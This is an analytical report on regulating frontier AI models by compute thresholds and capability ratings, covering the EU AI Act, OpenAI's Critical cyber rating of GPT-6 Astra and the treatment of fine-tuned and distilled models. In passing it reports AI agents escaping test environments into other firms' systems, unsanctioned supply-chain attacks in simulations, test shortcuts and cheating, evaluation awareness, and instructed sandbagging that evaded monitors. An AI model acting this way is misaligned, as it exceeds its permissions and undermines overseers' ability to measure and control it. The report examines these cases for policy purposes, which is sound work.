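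The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a shift away from technology-neutral rules. There is good evidence that a single number can rank models wrongly. In September 2025 the research institute Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. OpenAI had used relatively more compute in the later stages of training, which improved the model's reasoning.

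This example is less damaging to the Act than it looks, because both models were probably above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold only has to separate the most advanced models from the rest, without ranking them. It would fail if a model well below it matched the most advanced ones. Better algorithms make this more likely every year, because they produce the same ability with less compute. Distillation also makes it more likely, because the compute used to train the teacher model does not count towards the student's total.

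The compute threshold works like a screening test in a drug laboratory. It is applied early and takes little effort, and slower procedures can correct its errors. Providers can rebut false alarms, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold missed. But providers have a strong incentive to contest a false alarm and none to report a miss, so it is up to the Commission and its panel to find the misses. Nobody has published figures on how many there are.

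The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in the AI Act. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. Leading developers use more compute over time, so the threshold would have to rise for the class to contain only the most advanced models. The Act's definition favours this approach because it compares models with each other. But as algorithms improve, models can reach a given dangerous ability with less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep catching them. Someone mainly worried about help with chemical weapons, for example, would want to lower it, because that help does not become safer when stronger models appear. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, which would at least make the Commission choose between these aims.

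### Who can check the figure

If the developer of an open model publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate its training compute from those numbers, though the estimate leaves out private synthetic data. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. For the closed frontier models of 2026, the only compute figures appear to be the providers' own.

The Commission has more access than outsiders because, by its own account, providers must document the computing resources and energy they used and hand over the documentation on request. The energy figure is a rough check on the computing figure, since a training run of a given size on known chips uses a fairly predictable amount of electricity. But both figures come from the provider, so an official who suspected they were false would need invoices from a cloud company or readings from the data centre.

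The AI Office can also run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough. An evaluation may show that a model is as capable as the leading models, which would support a designation, but it cannot show how much compute was used in training. Someone inside the company may be more useful for that. The Commission has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

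The Future Society and other groups have written an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

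The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office, so his date is probably more reliable. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions the AI Office checking how much compute any company had used.

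Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which companies provide these models. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models and keep it up to date, but no list seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Without one, a company that builds on a closed model has to ask the provider whether the model belongs to the class.

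The 10^25 threshold also appears unchanged. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but not the rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is unclear whether any provider has contested its classification. The rebuttal procedure takes place between the provider and the Commission, and the guidelines do not require either to announce it. The Commission could therefore have accepted an argument that a rival provider would like to use, without the rival knowing.

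On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents where their AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. She said the Commission could open investigations next.

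## OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings of their own models

The European Union uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, but some AI developers classify their models directly by capability. Each company sets its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and announces the result.

OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023. They now cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the company must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

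### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and it has that rating only for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a security flaw unknown to the software's maker, an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and a hardened system has extra defences. A model also reaches the level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

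The definition contains no numbers, so OpenAI itself decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had confirmed that Astra was Critical. The release began two days later.

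The stricter rules therefore took effect 25 days before the rating was final. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under the rules for a High one.

### The evidence OpenAI published

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In this test, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled.

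To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and discovered two zero-days during the test. Another internal test had 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

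The most relevant experiments used widely deployed products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. After that, they could only monitor safety and check the results, not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

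These results fit most of the first condition. Astra worked without guidance and found unknown flaws in hardened software that people use. It is less clear that the results cover "many" systems, since the expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. It is also less clear that a browser is a "critical" system. OpenAI does not state which condition Astra met, but its summary refers to unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", which is close to the wording of the first condition.

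Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because OpenAI has withheld the product names and the details of the attacks, since publishing them could help attackers. The OPCW kept the structure of the Navalny agent secret for the same reason. In OpenAI's case, though, the affected companies have received reports of the flaws, so they at least could confirm or contradict its account.

### What outside testers found

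Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the success rates by how hard the company expected each challenge to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
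| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the expected difficulty was a poor guide to how well a model would do. This matters for any threshold that depends on the word "hardened", because a system's defences may not stop a model in the way a human expert would expect.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict the Critical rating, since both conditions require success against hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and they may also have put different amounts of effort into bringing out the model's full ability. OpenAI's experts let Astra run at its highest effort setting with up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular has not published comparable details. Irregular's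 browser attack was also less complete than OpenAI's, because its testers had turned off the sandbox, one of the browser's main defences.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, its result should count for more than Irregular's, because one success shows that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. The system card describes test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. But Irregular's finding shows that the rating depends on experiments that OpenAI ran and judged itself.

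Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced better evidence on the second condition. It built Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI told the models only their target, the scrambled password of an administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version. A typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

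The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This is close to devising a "novel strategy" from a general goal. A Romanian news report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, says the behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, but that is appropriate when testing what a model can do. The European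 Commission likewise does not remove a model from its class because it has safeguards.

All eleven runs attacked this network and succeeded, which is strong evidence about it but weak evidence about other networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped AISI, also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

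AISI had also tested Astra before its release, but to measure what the model tends to do without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes exercises in which other AI models simulated the whole environment, including outside software projects that Astra had no permission to attack. Astra attacked such targets in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). This result is a good reason for strict safeguards, but it is weak evidence on whether Astra meets the definition of Critical, since a much weaker model could attempt such attacks just as often and fail.

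### The biological and chemical thresholds

OpenAI rates Astra High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical weapons. A High model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human intervention.

OpenAI tests the first ability indirectly, because it cannot safely ask novices to make a weapon. It assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it checks whether the model can answer questions that require that skill. The thresholds in the table come from human experts' scores.

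| Test | Correct answers | Counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra refuses some of these questions because of its safety training, so a low score may reflect caution instead of ignorance. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. This doesn't change the outcome of three of the tests. In the 60-question test of unwritten knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because Astra had refused them or avoided a full answer. Without those 16, Astra would be well below the threshold.

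SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions when it scores its own tests. That method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%, still above the threshold. OpenAI's method is more cautious, but it can overstate what a model knows.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be too easy for current models and is considering retiring them. It also accepts that studies of people working in real laboratories could eventually change its conclusion.

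In the four tests for the Critical level, a model has to predict the results of unpublished biology experiments, such as how a mutation changes a protein. Astra scored below the threshold in all four. In two of them it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that it had not made a leap in this area. But OpenAI says most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also required less evidence for its first step in cybersecurity, where being unable to rule out the Critical level was enough to trigger the stricter rules. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because its scores were below the four provisional thresholds.

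Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its system cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it judges whether each model has crossed them. This can be hard to decide. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model may help a capable team a great deal without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But no measurement marks the point at which significant help becomes enough to cross CB-2, so another expert could accept all of Anthropic's findings and still put Mythos 5 in the higher class.

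OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds, so one company's ratings are not directly equivalent to the other's. A government that wanted a single class would have to choose one definition and test both companies' models against it.

### Why the same model can get different scores

Counting refusals is one of several choices that can change a result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a treaty set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model belonged to the class would depend on how METR scored those attempts.

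There are reasonable arguments for and against counting cheating as a failure. A model that finds a shortcut has not shown that it can do the task as intended. But it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been available, and in cybersecurity, the ability to find an unintended way through is often what worries people.

Errors in a test can make scores too high or too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. Of the 138 problems it examined, at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed checks that could reject correct solutions and so make a model's score too low. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole test is probably smaller.

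A flaw in one of OpenAI's retired biology tests could instead have made a good guess look like biological skill. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, and wasn't told how many did. But a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name, and some early versions of Astra inferred from this that only one protein would bind. The final version scored zero on the test anyway.

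Even a perfect test of knowledge might not predict what people can do with that knowledge. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 laboratory novices attempted biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Among the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages would correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

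The trial is direct evidence that good answers from a model may not be enough for a novice to succeed, and a reason to doubt ratings that rely on question-and-answer tests. But it had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate. The models were also more than a year old when OpenAI rated Astra. The trial therefore does not show that Astra is below the High threshold. A similar trial with current models and more participants would be better evidence than any of the four tests in the table.

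Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how well behaved the model is.

A model could deliberately do badly on tests of its capabilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors mostly failed to notice, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried. The experiment does not show that Astra does this unprompted, but it does make low scores weaker evidence than high ones, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot fake a working attack on a browser. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is therefore better supported than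 the finding that it is not Critical in biology.

### Treating a doubtful model as a member

OpenAI's response to such uncertainty is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as a member of a class when the developer cannot exclude that it belongs there. The argument for it is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model really belongs to the class, H the harm expected from leaving a member without safeguards, and C the cost of putting safeguards on a model that does not need them. Precaution is worthwhile if

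p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If H is 99 times as large as C, the developer should treat the model as a member whenever p is above 1%. This is the right policy even though it would restrict many models unnecessarily. But nobody knows p or H precisely, and a developer that wants to release a model can choose estimates that justify releasing it.

Precaution also gives a developer time to prepare. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Scores were rising quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A company that started building safeguards only after a model crossed the threshold would have to delay the release or release the model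 without them.

Much of the burden falls on users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. People who defend networks need many of the same abilities as attackers, so the limits also slow the finding and repairing of flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the safeguards can even stop work unrelated to security. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. These problems came with a confirmed rating, but a precautionary rating that turned out to be wrong would cause similar ones for no benefit.

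A rating can also slow the developer's own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had the right safeguards. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the rating, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not involve Astra.

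The rating can also become uninformative. The "cannot rule out" standard is very easy to meet, because tests can hardly ever prove that a model lacks an ability. If a developer treats every new model as High, the label no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones, and the developer has less reason to find out which those are. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating a month later. In September 2026, Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary.

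Precaution worked well in the Astra case, because the company acted on early signs and confirmed them within a month. But one confirmed case is not enough to tell how often precautionary ratings are wrong. A false alarm may never come to light if the developer keeps the safeguards and moves on to the next model. It would help to require developers to confirm or withdraw a precautionary rating within a set time, such as six months, and to publish the evidence either way.

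### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company that rates a model as a precaution must also decide whether all the duties of the class apply or only some of them. OpenAI faced this decision in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

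The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards that its own framework required. The disputed safeguards were meant to prevent harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions, rather than from malicious users. The accusation mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The group argued that OpenAI had put the model in the High class and therefore had to meet that class's requirements.

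OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. The company had tested for autonomy indirectly, and its experts had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous on this point and said it intended to clarify the wording.

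OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, since a model that cannot act independently for long is less likely to cause serious damage. But OpenAI treated the model as High in one ability because it could not rule that level out, while accepting indirect tests as sufficient evidence that the model lacked autonomy. To apply the same caution to both abilities, it would have had to ask whether it could rule out autonomy as well.

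The ambiguity is also a weak defence. The rule of lenity protects defendants from unclear laws that someone else wrote, but OpenAI wrote its own framework and could have changed the wording before the release. If doubts about a framework always favour the developer that wrote it, the developer has a reason to leave it vague.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover both kinds of harm. The company monitors the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, both in its own work and in customers' use of tools, and can stop a task automatically. The earlier argument was harder to make under the Critical rating, because the first condition in that rating's definition already includes working without human intervention.

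## Fine-tuned, distilled and scaffolded versions of a listed AI model

A developer rates a model at one point in time, but the model usually changes afterwards. The developer keeps training it, customers adapt it to their own work, rivals train smaller models on its answers, and programmers add tools around it. A chemist can classify an isotope-labelled chemical as its parent molecule because the label hardly changes what the chemical does. But a modified AI model can be weaker than its source, stronger, or stronger in only one subject, so it is much less clear that it should keep its source's status.

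### The one-third rule in the European Union

In the European Union, the treatment of a modified model depends on who modified it. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

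If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, it uses a fixed limit. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes that a model belongs to that class. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 280,000 hours at half its peak speed.

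| What the company knows about the original | Limit | Result for 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | A twentieth of the limit |
| It has systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 15% of the limit |
| It has no systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 15 times the limit |

If the original model in the last row actually took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit would be a third of that, 1.7 × 10^24, and the company would be well below it. The company becomes a provider only because it could not find out how much compute the original took. Developers who publish their training compute therefore spare the people who build on their models some legal trouble.

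The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Training on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 400 billion parameters and a hundredth of that for one with 4 billion. Under a fixed limit, people who modify large models would reach it with far less data than people who modify small ones.

A modifier that crosses the limit with a model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and the data it used. The European Commission says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not cross the limit. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a modified version past the limit also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties of the class. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what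 so much extra training will do. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a lot to ask when anyone can download the weights.

Several companies can also each stay below the limit while together changing a model a great deal. If three companies in turn add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the last version has used about 2.2 times as much compute as the original. The guidelines have no rule for adding up such contributions.

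It is sometimes unclear who counts as the modifier, as when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service without holding the weights. The Commission wants to decide such cases individually. It suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would usually favour treating the developer as the modifier.

### Why a provider's own training does not create a new model

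Orrick points out that the one-third limit never applies to the original provider, because all of the provider's later training counts as part of the same model. The European Commission considers the model's life to begin with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. The Commission also counts training that the provider pays someone else to do.

The Commission explains that developers work in overlapping steps, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. They may merge the weights of several versions, distil one version into another, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). The Act also requires a provider to keep assessing the risks and updating the documents for as long as the model is in use. If every update created a new model, the provider would need new documents for each small revision, and could argue that an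 earlier risk assessment concerned a model that no longer exists.

The two rules can lead to different results for identical weights. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify the Commission. If another company had done the same additional training, it would have used only a sixth of the original compute and would not count as a provider. The original provider's total would still be 9 × 10^24, so apparently nobody would have to notify the Commission.

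### How California and New York count later training

California's SB 53 sets its limit for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model.

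The law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power on the model. If one company supplies the first 9 × 10^25 operations and another the remaining 2 × 10^25, the total passes that threshold though neither company's share does, so on the most natural reading neither has any duties. A court might read the definition more broadly, and the law firm Cooley's note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether these laws cover them.

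SB 53 also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to describe in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The modified version automatically keeps the original model's status, but the developer has to reassess its risks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally went further by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

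Each part of that definition left a gap. It did not cover a student as large as its teacher, or one trained by reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. It also did not cover a student of a student, because the teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost. Most importantly, the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company could have distilled a leading model for $6 million without taking on those duties.

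Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 omits the clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the old article and adopts California's definition almost word for word. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a distilled model will be a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

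The amendment also removed a less noticed provision, which has no equivalent in the new list of what a framework must contain. The New York State Senate's earlier text required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. Those tests would have covered every way a derivative can become more dangerous than the original model.

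California's legislature may have to pass further legislation, because SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

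### The American control on model weights

The US export control of January 2025 came closest to making a model's status permanent. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used in fine-tuning. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that weights produced abroad that were already controlled stayed controlled after fine-tuning or quantisation.

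It makes sense for export controls to still apply to a model after a little extra training. Otherwise, an exporter could do that training overnight and then, without a licence, copy the weights and send them abroad in moments. But the entry did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, so an open model of the same ability could be exported without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, and it withdrew the control in November 2026. As a result, nobody knows how well inherited status would have worked in practice.

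An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined changes to a model more broadly than any of these laws. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's term "post-training modification" covered fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and integration into other software. A fine-tuned version would have belonged to the class in its own right only if the fine-tuning used more compute than a limit set by a new state office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

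### What fine-tuning can add

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification matters. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published improvements to finished models, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They estimated that achieving the same gain through training alone would have taken more than five times as much compute for most of the improvements, and more than 20 times as much for some. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

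If a model was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification that adds 1% brings the total to 3.03 × 10^24, but on the tasks it improves, the model may perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. This gain would not show up under any law that counts compute. The estimates come from particular benchmarks, not from the researchers' own experiments, so a fivefold gain on one test does not make the whole model five times better. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile with a limit of one third.

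Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous retraining could make them. Once the weights were public, the company could not take them back or stop anyone from retraining them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Acting as technically skilled attackers, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it not to refuse requests, then used reinforcement learning on biology tasks in which it could browse the web and on hacking exercises.

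The retrained model still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. It did slightly better in biology than the open models then available. OpenAI took these results as a reason to go ahead with the release.

The test is good evidence about gpt-oss and the training methods of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the source model was below the High level and a model just under a threshold would need much less improvement to cross it. OpenAI also ran the test and judged the result itself, although outside experts reviewed the method. The design is the most useful part for a regulator, because OpenAI rated the original model by the most dangerous version it could make from it. A developer that does this properly has less need to determine the status of each later version.

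The EU's limit would not have covered such a modification. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Another company would have to use about 700,000 H100-hours to modify the model before it became a provider.

Later research has examined whether developers can make fine-tuning harder. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, far more than models protected by earlier methods. However, it could still use the information if the prompt included it, so a search tool could undo part of the protection.

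Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, reported less encouraging results for a different kind of model, the genetic sequence model Evo 2. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, but fine-tuning restored some of the missing predictive ability. Together, the two studies suggest that data filtering can delay a determined modifier but does not guarantee that a derivative stays as harmless as its source.

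Much fine-tuning is meant to remove refusals, which takes little effort. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This fine-tuning doesn't change a model's class if regulators classify models by what they can do without safeguards, as the European Commission does. But it can move a model into a higher class if regulators give credit for refusals.

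### How much a student learns, and at what cost

Distillation separates ability from compute even more sharply. The clearest figures are for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger model. DeepSeek also trained another version using reinforcement learning without a teacher. All three versions were tested on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year.

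| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Compute of the extra training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat version | None | 26.7% |
| s1, with 1,000 examples | About 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek's student, with 800,000 examples | About 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, no teacher | Not published | 47.0% |

The figure for s1 assumes that 16 H100 chips ran at half their peak speed for the 26 minutes of training. The figure for DeepSeek's student is rougher, because it assumes two passes through the data and an average of 5,000 tokens per example. Different teams measured the scores, and one AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. DeepSeek's student came close to its teacher, which scored 79.8%.

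Alibaba trained the original on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's extra training therefore used about 0.04% of the original compute, and the extra training for s1 used roughly 0.0003%. Under the one-third rule, DeepSeek could have used almost 800 times as much compute as it did before it became the provider of a new model.

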